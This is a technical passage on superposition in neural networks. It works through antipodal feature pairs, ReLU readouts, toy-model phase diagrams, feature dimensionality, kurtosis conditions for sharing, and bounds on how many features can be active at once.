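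That conclusion holds for a pair of features, or for a feature that overlaps with only a few others. A feature that overlaps with all n − 1 others has simultaneous interference whenever it is active together with any of them. In the 10,000-feature example, about ten others are active at the same time, so this happens on practically every input where the feature is active. The errors there are still small because the overlaps are small. In small toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features often overlap with only a few others, in which case the p² argument applies directly.

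### Two features in one dimension

The antipodal pair is the smallest case in which a nonlinearity makes superposition work, and its errors are easy to calculate in full. Two features share one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the only activation is h = x₁ − x₂ and the tied readouts are h and −h. Shi and colleagues work out the case of independent binary features and a ReLU after each projection:

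| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Readouts after ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

When only one feature is active, its interference with the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, so the expected error is 2p². If the layer instead stored only feature 1 and always returned 0 for feature 2, the expected error would be p. Storing both features therefore gives a lower expected error when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller.

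Each feature has an error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

or 0.99 at p = 0.01. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

Sparsity does not improve the R² of a linear readout of the same activation. The covariance of x₁ and h is σ², and h has a variance of 2σ², so their squared correlation is σ⁴/(σ² · 2σ²) = 1/2. The best linear estimate of x₁ is p + h/2, and its R² is 1/2 for every p. When only feature 2 is active, this estimate is p − 1/2 instead of 0, an error that the ReLU readout avoids. The mean squared errors of the best linear estimates for the two features sum to σ², the same total as if the layer stored one feature and guessed the mean of the other.

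Researchers often test whether a network represents a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe, to its activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low probe score does not show that the feature is missing. In the antipodal pair, a linear probe would explain half of each feature's variance, even when a ReLU could recover nearly all of it.

The crossover at p = 1/2 depends on what each method is allowed to do. Guessing the mean of the dropped feature, instead of 0, lowers that method's error from p to p(1 − p), and the pair is then better only when 2p² < p(1 − p), or p < 1/3. But this comparison gives the dropped feature a constant and denies one to the pair. When h = 0, both features are active with probability q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The readouts ReLU((1 − q)h + q) and ReLU(−(1 − q)h + q) return q for both features when h = 0 and remain exact when one feature is active,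 as long as p is at most 1/2. Their total error is

2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

which is lower than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2. At p = 1/3, it is 0.178 against 0.222. With this adjustment, the crossover returns to 1/2.

The distribution of values also matters. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, active features have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two active features rarely cancel completely. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the ReLU readouts are 0.5 and 0. For such values, the crossover is at p = 4/7 if the pair has no bias and the dropped feature is guessed at its mean. For features active on one input in a thousand, p is so far below all of these crossovers that the choice between them makes no difference.

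For binary features, no decoder can correct the remaining error, because h is the same when both features are active as when neither is. The method also requires nonnegative feature values. If feature 1 could be −1, it would produce the same h as feature 2 at 1, so the sign of h would no longer show which one was active.

### Three features in a plane

The same idea extends to two dimensions with three directions at 120 degrees, where each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with value t, the tied readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU changes them to t, 0 and 0. Recovery is exact for any positive t, whereas a linear readout of three independent features in two dimensions can reach an average R² of at most 2/3.

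When two features are active with value 1, they reduce each other's readouts to 1/2, while the inactive feature has a readout of −1. The ReLU returns 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which picks out the right features but halves their values. If the features are binary, a threshold at 1/4 would recover both values exactly. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h = 0, the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish these two inputs, and that the error grows without limit as the three values increase together.

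For independent binary features, the triangle's expected ReLU error is 3p²(1 − p) × 1/2 from pairs plus p³ × 3 from triples, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³ in total. Using one antipodal pair and giving the third feature its own dimension has an expected error of 2p², so the triangle is better when p is below 1/3. The triangle has three pairs of features that can be active together instead of one, but each active pair causes much less error.

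Elhage and colleagues explain the general pattern by splitting the training error according to the number of active features. For a fixed n, inputs with at most one active feature dominate as p approaches zero. When only feature i is active, the error on another readout j is

ReLU((wⱼ · wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ)²

where bⱼ is the bias. If the overlap is negative and the bias is not positive, this term is zero. Following the same logic, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. That is right for alternating interference, but when both features are active, a negative overlap is harmful too, as the antipodal pair shows. The approximation also requires np to be small. In the 10,000-feature example, only about one input in 2,000 has fewer than two active features.

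There is also a limit on how many directions can avoid positive overlaps. Suppose that no two directions in a set have a positive dot product. Pick one of them, w, and remove from each of the others its component along w. For any two of the others, u and v, the new dot product is

u · v − (u · w)(v · w)

Both u · w and v · w are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and subtracting it from u · v leaves a result that is still zero or negative. Only a direction exactly opposite to w can vanish in this step. Each step removes one dimension and at most two directions, so m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions. Antipodal pairs on m perpendicular axes reach this maximum.

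With more than 2m features, some overlaps must be positive, so a ReLU alone will let some of the interference through. About half of the overlaps among random directions are positive, which is why adding a ReLU without a bias only halved the error in the 10,000-feature example.

### What a negative bias removes and what it costs

A negative bias raises the threshold above which the ReLU gives a nonzero output. If the largest positive interference on inactive features is c, a bias of −c makes the ReLU output zero for all of them. The same bias also subtracts c from the readout of every active feature, so any readout below c becomes zero too.

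In the 10,000-feature example, a bias of −0.3 is three times the typical noise. It removes almost all the noise from inactive readouts, and most of the remaining error comes from active readouts being 0.3 too low. Multiplying the output by 1/0.7 brings active features back to about 1 and raises R² from 0.9 to about 0.97. This correction works only for binary features, since a true value of 0.5 would come out as about 0.29. Gurnee and colleagues expect features with continuous values to suffer more from interference, because a small value of one feature can look just like interference from a large value of another.

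Rarer features allow a smaller bias, since the noise shrinks with √(k/m). For sparse, weakly correlated features, Prieto and colleagues describe the goal as a bias that removes nearly all interference on average and directions whose length stays near 1, so that the signal survives. Both conditions can hold only if the interference is already small.

Longer directions offer another way to compensate for the bias, and for mutually exclusive binary features it works perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues place n such features evenly around a circle in two dimensions and choose the squared length g of the directions and the bias b so that

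g(1 − cos(360°/n)) = 1 and b = −g cos(360°/n)

For five features, g is about 1.45 and b is about −0.45. An active feature's readout is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours' readouts are 0.45 − 0.45, which is exactly zero, and the two features further away have negative readouts, which the ReLU sets to zero. The construction works for any n. It suits features such as the possible two-word phrases, since only one of them can end at a given word.

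The readout becomes inaccurate when the features are not exactly binary. With five features, a value of 0.5 has a readout of about 0.28, and values below 0.31 are read out as zero. With 100 features, g rises to 507 and b falls to −506, so even an active feature with a value of 0.99 has a readout of zero. Two neighbouring features active together would raise each other's readouts by about 506. The ReLU therefore lets the plane hold any number of features only if no two are active at once and active features never vary in value.

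In many networks, the right size for the bias also depends on normalization, which rescales the activation vector to a fixed length before the next layer. As Vompa notes, this multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the fixed length is √m and the directions are random, the noise in an inactive feature's readout is about 1 for any k, while the signal of an active binary feature is about √(m/k). In 1,000 dimensions, that signal is 10 with ten features active and 3.2 with 100. A single bias can therefore filter inactive features equally well on all inputs, but active features have lower readouts on inputs where many others are active.

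### Linear models with a more lenient loss

Whether a toy model needs a nonlinearity also depends on which errors its training loss counts. For example, a linear model could represent 100 features in two dimensions with a loss that counts only the readout error on the one active feature, not the errors on the other 99. If every feature direction has length 1, the active feature's tied readout is exact however the directions are arranged, even if all 100 are the same. The loss then contains no interference for a ReLU to remove.

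A projection readout includes interference from all the other features active at the same time. Suppose the 100 feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and each of the 99 features other than the target is present on 95% of inputs, independently, with a value between 0 and 0.1. Together they make the target's readout vary by about 0.21. This may be tolerable for a target with values up to 1, but only because the other features are so weak. If their values also ranged up to 1, the variation would be about 2.1.

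Picking the largest of the 100 readouts identifies a single active feature in this arrangement, provided the directions have almost exactly the same length. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.998, so a neighbour that is 1% longer would have a higher readout than the active feature. But taking a maximum is a nonlinear operation, even if it happens outside the model. The softmax at the output of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities, does something similar by favouring the highest scores.

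With one binary feature active, the usual loss would also count the squared errors of the 99 inactive readouts, which add up to 49. A later layer that used all 100 readouts without a nonlinearity would receive all of that error. Elhage and colleagues include a ReLU in their toy model partly for this reason, since a real network applies an activation function when it computes with its features.

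## When training makes features share dimensions

Researchers can pick the antipodal pair and the triangle by hand. A network learns its feature directions through training, which changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, so networks might never use a good arrangement even if one exists. Elhage and colleagues trained small models on artificial features to find out when features end up sharing dimensions.

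### The toy model

Each input in their experiments is a list of n feature values. Every value is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1, independently of the rest. The model adds up the feature directions, scaled by these values, to get an activation vector h with only m components. It then tries to recover every value with a tied readout, a bias and a ReLU:

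x̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the average of

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a fixed weight that determines how much an error on that feature counts. In a network that classifies dog breeds, for example, a feature for floppy ears would have a high importance, because errors on it would often lead to the wrong breed.

Two numbers measure whether a trained model represents a feature and how much that feature shares its dimension with others. The first is the length of wᵢ, which is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The second is the sum of the squared projections of all other features' directions onto the line through wᵢ. This sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself. If it reaches 1, some combination of other features can affect the readout as strongly as the feature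 itself can.

### More features fit as p falls

In the smallest of these experiments, the model has two dimensions for five features of different importance. When the features are dense, the model gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At p = 0.2, it stores the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At p = 0.1, it represents all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

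A larger experiment has 20 features in five dimensions. Importance falls by 30% from each feature to the next, so the last is about a thousandth as important as the first. The linear baseline represents only the five most important features at every value of p. With a ReLU, the model does the same when p = 1, but it represents more features as p falls. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important keep their own. At the lowest values of p, every feature shares dimensions, some overlaps are positive, and the biases turn negative. Elhage and colleagues found much the same progression with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

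In a model without superposition, a represented feature has a bias of zero, while a dropped feature has a bias equal to its mean, because the best output for it is a constant.

### Feature benefit against interference

To explain these results, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. Written out in full, the expected loss is

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

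where each L with subscript k adds up the losses for every possible choice of k active features. L₀ is the loss on an empty input, where the correct output is zero everywhere, so it only penalizes positive biases. L₁ is more informative. If the active feature has value 1, it is

L₁ = Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

with the second sum running over all i and j that differ.

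The first sum measures how well the model reads the active feature. With no bias, feature i contributes Iᵢ to this sum if the model drops it and nothing if its direction has length 1. Elhage and colleagues call this reduction the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference that the active feature causes in the readouts of the inactive ones. Training has to balance the two because lengthening a feature's direction increases its benefit but also its interference with features whose directions overlap with it.

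A linear model faces a similar trade-off. Adapting a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write its loss as roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)²

In the linear baseline, every overlap adds to the loss, whatever its sign, so the model never represents more than m features. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to L₁. Since m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions without positive overlap, a model can represent up to 2m features, in antipodal pairs, without interference on inputs with one active feature.

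This limit helps explain the order of the arrangements in the smallest experiment. Two dimensions can hold two antipodal pairs, whose errors become negligible as p falls. With a fifth feature, some overlaps must be positive, which causes interference even when only one feature is active. This interference therefore shrinks no faster than the benefit of representing the fifth feature. The pentagon can be the better arrangement only if it has the lower L₁ and p is small enough that errors on inputs with several active features don't outweigh that advantage.

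How small p must be for L₁ to dominate depends on n. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose two active features and n ways to choose one, so the ratio of inputs with two active features to inputs with one is

(n − 1)p / (2(1 − p))

For five features at p = 0.1, the ratio is 0.22, so L₁ is a reasonable guide. For 400 features at p = 0.01, it is about 2, and about 91% of inputs have at least two active features. To bring the ratio down to 0.1 with 400 features, p would have to be about 0.0005. L₁ dominates only if np, the average number of active features, is small, so features must be active more rarely when there are more of them.

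An important exception occurs when the features fall into groups and directions in different groups are perpendicular. Each readout then picks up interference only from its own group, so the total loss is the sum of the groups' losses, and each group has its own expansion with n equal to the group's size. In an antipodal pair at p = 0.01, inputs with both features active are only about 1/200 as common as inputs with one, even if the layer holds 398 other features. Elhage and colleagues often found small groups of this kind, which may be why L₁ predicts their results as well as it does.

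### Two features and one dimension

During training, a model seems to drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or make it share one. To see when each happens, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1 and varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest.

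The result is a phase diagram, which maps the conditions under which each outcome occurs. "Toy Models of Superposition" compares it with a calculation that considers only three candidates: storing feature 1 alone, storing feature 2 alone, and storing both as an antipodal pair. In both the diagram and the calculation, the outcome changes abruptly at certain boundaries. In the calculation, this happens because the losses of two candidates cross, which changes which one has the lower loss.

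The boundary between dropping feature 2 and sharing is easy to derive. Let I be the importance of feature 2, with I at most 1. When both features of an antipodal pair are active, each readout is too low by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that smaller value averages 1/6. Without a bias, the pair therefore has an expected loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 and always returning its mean costs I times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). The pair is better when

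p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For equally important features, this is the 4/7 given earlier, but it falls to 0.16 for I = 0.1 and to about 0.02 for I = 0.01. A less important feature has to be rarer before sharing is worthwhile, because storing it also adds error to a more important feature.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the comparison with three features in two dimensions but left out the triangle. This doesn't change which arrangement is best for equally important features whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, if directions have length 1 and there are no biases. The triangle's expected loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8, which is higher at every p than the p²/3 for one antipodal pair and one dedicated dimension. For binary features, the triangle was better at small p in the earlier calculation, so the best arrangement of three features depends on how their values vary when they are active.

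### A regime the diagram missed

Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss of the two-feature model without biases, for all weights. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, he reported an outcome outside their three candidates. When the features are dense and both important, the loss is lowest if both have a weight of about 1/√2 with the same sign, so they point in the same direction. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime.

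In this regime h is proportional to x₁ + x₂, and both readouts return the average of the two values. For equally important features, this confused arrangement has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature without using a bias gives a loss of p/3, which is always higher. An antipodal pair with directions of length 1 has a loss of p²/3, which is lower than that of the confused arrangement only when p is below 4/7. When both features are always active (p = 1), the confused arrangement has a quarter of the loss of either alternative.

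Part of that advantage comes from leaving out the bias, because the sum of two usually active features is a fair substitute for the missing constant. With a bias, the readout of a dropped feature can return the feature's mean, which lowers the loss from dropping it to p/3 − p²/4, the same as in the confused arrangement.

At any p, each readout accounts for only half of its feature's variance. That is too little for the regime to count as superposition, even though the two directions overlap completely.

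McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with p, which explains a blurry area in the phase diagram from the trained models. Under some conditions the loss has two minima and training can settle in the worse one, so a phase diagram based on trained models does not always show the arrangement with the lowest loss.

Several groups, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, replicated the basic experiments. The Redwood team found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the phase boundaries are specific to this model, even if the trade-off behind them is more general.

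### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then gave all features the same importance and trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The squared length of a direction is about 1 for a represented feature and about 0 for a dropped one, so the sum of these squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. They divided m by this sum to get the number of dimensions per feature. This ratio falls as the features become rarer, but it stays near 1/2 over a wide range of p, where the model arranges its features in antipodal pairs.

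To look at single features, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

with the sum running over every j, including i itself. A feature that overlaps with no others has a dimensionality of 1. For a member of an antipodal pair, the sum is 1 + 1, which gives 1/2. In a triangle it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, which gives 2/3. In a pentagon the squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5, or 2/5. In each case the result is the number of dimensions in the group divided by the number of features.

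| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

(A square antiprism is a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees, usually with its height adjusted.) Features in the trained models cluster at these fractions. Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The resemblance makes sense because, if the model represents a fixed number of features with length 1 and no bias, minimizing L₁ means placing points on a sphere so that their positive overlaps are small.

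Larger shapes often split into perpendicular groups. For example, five points on an ordinary sphere can form a triangle around the equator with a point at each pole. The trained models have features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, as expected from a triangle in two dimensions and a separate antipodal pair in the third. If all five features shared the three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5.

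A feature's dimensionality does not show whether a model can recover it. Dimensionality depends on squared overlaps between features, so positive and negative overlaps of the same size give the same value. The two features in McGrath's confused regime point the same way, but each has a dimensionality of 1/2, like the features in an antipodal pair.

The shapes also depend on how alike the features are. With five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the model forms a regular pentagon. If one feature is active more often than the rest, the other directions move away from it, and if it is active less often, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model drops it and arranges the other four as two antipodal pairs. Gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement here, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest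 loss. They say some of the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and suspect that at least part of it is peculiar to the toy model.

### Why the fractions add up to m

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities of all features add up to about m when the directions are well spread. In another comment on the paper, Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, connected this to leverage scores, a standard linear algebra measure of how much each vector in a set contributes to the space the set spans. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues developed the connection into a theory of the shapes.

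Their argument uses the m × m matrix F = Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ, which adds up the contributions of all directions. The sum of squared overlaps for feature i is wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴/(wᵢᵀFwᵢ). If the directions span all m dimensions, F has an inverse, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), and therefore Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ

The right-hand side is the leverage score. The leverage scores of all features sum to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m, so the dimensionalities sum to at most m.

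They reach m only if equality holds for every feature, which requires each wᵢ to be an eigenvector of F. Because F is symmetric, its eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. The features must therefore fall into groups, one for each eigenvalue, with no interference between groups, and each group must form a tight frame in its own subspace. Triangles, pentagons and antiprisms are all tight frames, so this condition accounts for all the listed shapes.

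To test the condition, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and values of p from 1 to 0.01. The features' dimensionalities added up to about m throughout. The match was slightly worse for very rare features, some of which spread over several eigenspaces.

For narrow models, though, a sum close to m is weak evidence of special structure. Random directions of equal length each have a dimensionality of about m/(n + m − 1). With 1,024 features in 16 dimensions, the sum is about 15.8, almost the maximum, without any small groups. With 512 dimensions, the sum would be only about 342, so the near-match at that width does show that training arranged the directions. The theorem also allows all the features to form a single group that fills the space, and nearly random directions come close to that when n is much larger than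 m.

### Which distributions favour sharing

In the toy model so far, p sets how often a feature is active, but the calculations also depend on the distribution of its values. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a condition that covers both. They studied a simpler, quadratic toy model in which the best arrangement has an exact formula. Its features are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and differ in importance. What decides whether they share dimensions is their kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's variation comes from rare, large values:

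κ = E[x⁴] / E[x²]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If κ is 3 or less, the best arrangement is all or nothing, with a full dimension for each of the m most important features and none for the rest. If κ is above 3, features of intermediate importance share. The best capacity for feature i, which Shi and colleagues show is the same quantity as its dimensionality, is

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)Iᵢ/λ − 2) / (κ − 3)

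cut off at 0 and 1. The number λ acts as a price for capacity and takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above λ and nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(κ − 1). Between these limits it gets a fraction.

Rare features usually have a high kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are a or −a with equal chance, then κ = 1/p, so sharing begins when p is below 1/3. The range of importances at which features share dimensions widens as p falls. Its upper limit is twice its lower limit at p = 0.2 and about 50 times its lower limit at p = 0.01.

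The reason is similar to the earlier comparison between p and p². The squared error of a quadratic model depends on averages of products of four feature values. When all four values come from one feature, the average is E[x⁴], which equals κ and grows as the feature becomes rarer. When two come from each of two different features, the average is E[xᵢ²]E[xⱼ²], which stays at 1 because the variances are fixed. So as features become rarer, the benefit of representing one grows relative to the interference between features.

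A sparse feature can fall below the kurtosis threshold of 3, and a heavy-tailed feature that is never exactly zero can exceed it. For example, a feature that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has, after subtracting its mean, a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. At p = 0.3 this is about 1.8, which is below the threshold even though the feature is absent on most inputs. The threshold also applies specifically to the quadratic model. Shi and colleagues note that this model can favour one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms several small ones.

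### Partial and full representation

The quadratic model predicts that when all features are equally important and equally rare, and κ is above 3, they will all get the same capacity, m/n, and none will be dropped. The ReLU model behaves differently. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained it with 10,000 identical features, an average of 50 of them active per input, and varied the number of dimensions. Active features had values between 0 and 2.

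In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two. As the width m increased, more features joined the first group, until at a critical width the groups merged and all features had nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues call these regimes partial and full representation. Both involve superposition, because even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions.

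Inputs with zero or one active feature almost never occur in this experiment, so L₁ doesn't explain the results. Guo and colleagues instead treat the interference on a readout as normally distributed noise. Its size is about s√(k/m), as in the earlier calculation, except that k counts only represented features.

Dropping a feature costs about its variance, p times the mean square of an active value, whatever the width. The cost of representing it depends on the noise. Inactive readouts are about 1/p times as common as active ones, so the bias has to be low enough to remove nearly all of their noise, which takes about √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations. That bias also lowers the readouts of active features, and longer directions can't fully make up for this if the active values vary. Guo and colleagues find that with every feature represented, the remaining error per feature is approximately

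2v p² (n/m) ln(1/p)

where v is the variance of the values of active features. (For binary features v is zero and this term disappears.)

Since each represented feature adds noise to the readouts of all the others, a narrow model has a lower total loss if it keeps only some of them. Full representation becomes worthwhile when the two costs are of similar size, which happens at a width of order

k ln(n/k)

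with k the average number of active features. For the experiment this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The trained models followed this scaling closely.

Making features rarer reduces the loss more steeply above the critical width than below it. Well below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to k and hardly depends on m, because most of it comes from dropped features. Rarer features then reduce the loss only in proportion to their variance, much as with a linear readout. Well above the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to k²/m, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the number of active features roughly quarters the loss and doubling the width roughly halves it.

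By the same formula, the earlier experiment with 400 features in 30 dimensions would have needed roughly 92 dimensions for full representation at p = 0.1 and 18 at p = 0.01. If the constant is close to 1, that model moved from partial to full representation at some p between 0.1 and 0.01. The estimate is rough because the theory assumes that many features are active at once, while only about four are active at p = 0.01.

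Guo and colleagues also made some features active more often than others. The models represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last, so representing all of them took more dimensions than with identical features. But the total loss was lower, because frequent features received a larger share of the space and less interference. So in a network of limited width, rarity makes it easier for features as a whole to share dimensions, but a single feature is more likely to be dropped if it is rarer than the others.

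### Mixed neurons when there is room to spare

In all of these models, features share dimensions because there are too few, but neurons can also come to respond to several features when there is no shortage. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights can start several features close to the same neuron, and training can keep them there if it includes noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity. They demonstrated the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also cites this work as evidence that initialization can produce polysemantic neurons despite sufficient capacity.

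Random placement is unlikely to avoid such collisions. If each of 100 features started near a neuron chosen at random from 1,000, we would expect about five of the 4,950 pairs of features to share a neuron, since each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Ruling out collisions would take far more neurons than features.

Whether removing the mixing raises the loss can depend on what caused it. In the toy models with too few dimensions, Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition by penalizing the size of the activations, but the loss rose because the model then represented fewer features. If the mixing comes from initialization, removing it need not raise the loss. In a comment on their paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported that a different initialization and training method gave similar toy models one feature per neuron, with no apparent increase in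 loss in at least some limiting cases.

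## How many features can be active at once

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a threshold after the projection is almost perfect when 10 features are active and poor when 100 are. The limit depends on the decoder and on whether it must succeed on every input with k active features or only on most of them. If the active features have values of similar size, the following widths are enough, up to constant factors:

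| Decoder | Inputs on which it succeeds | Width m |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, with or without a threshold | Every input with k active features | k² log n |
| Projection with a threshold | Most inputs with k randomly chosen active features | k log n |
| Sparse optimization, a search over all feature values | Every input with k active features | k log(n/k) |

### Every input with k active features

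Suppose that at most k features are active, that their values lie between −1 and 1, and that the feature directions have length 1 and coherence μ. Each active feature shifts the tied readout of any other feature by at most μ, so the total interference on a readout is at most kμ. If μ is less than ε/k, this interference stays below a tolerance ε on every such input.

Random directions can meet this condition. By the earlier count, m dimensions have room for e^(mt²/4) directions whose overlaps all stay within t. With t = ε/k, that number reaches n when

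m = 4k² ln n / ε²

Garg and colleagues prove their upper bound this way. For binary features and a threshold of 1/2, ε can be 1/2, so 16k² ln n dimensions are enough for n features with k active. With 10 active, ten million features need at most about 26,000 dimensions. For 10,000 features the bound is about 14,700, which doesn't help because 10,000 dimensions are enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction and avoid interference.

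In 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 random directions have a coherence of about 0.18. Two active features then add at most 0.36 of interference to an inactive feature's readout, but three could add 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 is guaranteed to work only up to k = 2. A threshold of 0.59 would extend the guarantee to k = 3, because only the other two active features can lower an active feature's readout, which therefore stays at 0.64 or above.

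Better directions would allow more active features, but the Welch bound puts the coherence at 0.030 or higher, which limits this argument to 16 active features. When n is much larger than m, the coherence can't be much below 1/√m, so the argument covers at most about √m/2 active features.

### Why other readout directions don't help much

The bound kμ might be too pessimistic, or separate readout directions might avoid most of the interference. Garg and colleagues rule out any large improvement. They prove that if readouts vᵢ · h have errors below ε on every input with at most k active features, the width must be at least of order

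(k²/log k) log(n/k)

for a fixed ε. This is smaller than the sufficient width by little more than a factor of log k. The proof assumes a smaller width and finds an input on which some readout fails:

1. Arrange the dot products vᵢ · wⱼ in an n × n matrix. When only feature i is active, with value 1, its readout is vᵢ · wᵢ. Every diagonal entry must therefore be within ε of 1.
2. Call an entry off the diagonal large if its size exceeds ε/k. If a row has 2k large entries, at least k of them have the same sign. When exactly those k features are active with value 1, the interference exceeds k × ε/k = ε and the readout fails. So no row can have 2k large entries.
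3. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere resembles the identity, which has full rank. By a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon, an r × r matrix of this kind, with no other entry above δ in size, has a rank of at least order log r/(δ² log(1/δ)). Here δ is about ε/k, which makes the rank at least of order (k²/log k) log r. The matrix of dot products has rank at most m. If m is smaller than that, every set of r features must include a pair with a large entry.
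4. Draw a point for each feature and link two points if either of their two entries is large. Every set of r points now contains a link. Turán's theorem says that such a graph has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 links. (The most economical way to build one is to divide the points into r − 1 equal clusters and link all the points within each cluster.)
5. Each link supplies at least one large entry, so the average row has at least n/(2r) − 1/2 of them. With r = n/(4k + 1), that is 2k, which step 2 rules out.

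These inputs only use the values 0 and 1, so the result also applies to features that are never negative. The theorem requires n to be greater than 5k³/ε², so with 10,000 features and ε = 1/2, it covers k up to 7. Some such condition is unavoidable, since n dimensions are always enough for n features.

The proof has to work with the products vᵢ · wⱼ because the feature directions themselves need not be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues show this with a construction that is easiest to follow in a slightly simplified form. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ in m − 2 dimensions, and let a and b be unit vectors along the two remaining axes. Then set

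wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b

The added parts are orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ, so vᵢ · wⱼ = cᵢ · cⱼ and the readouts work as well as before. But any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each feature direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its own readout direction. With tied readouts, the shared component would cause a large offset. Separate readouts can remove this kind of interference, but the k² requirement still applies. If all the vectors must have length close to 1, the construction fails, because vᵢ · wᵢ can then be near 1 only if vᵢ and wᵢ nearly coincide.

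### Adding a bias and an activation function

Garg and colleagues show that this limit still applies to binary features when a nonlinearity follows the projection, even though the nonlinearity greatly reduces the average error. Suppose that each feature has a threshold tᵢ, and that vᵢ · h exceeds tᵢ exactly when feature i is active, on every input with at most k active features. They rescale each readout so that vᵢ · wᵢ = 1, so tᵢ must be below 1. If the width is too small, then by the same counting argument some row i has 2k entries larger than 1/k in size. If k of them are positive, activating those k features causes a false detection, because it pushes the readout above 1 while feature i is inactive.

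The paper writes out only this positive case, but a small change covers the negative one. If we instead look for entries larger than 1/(k − 1) in magnitude, and activate feature i together with k − 1 such features whose entries are negative, the readout of feature i is below zero. The threshold can't be negative, because the readout is zero on an empty input, so the decoder misses feature i.

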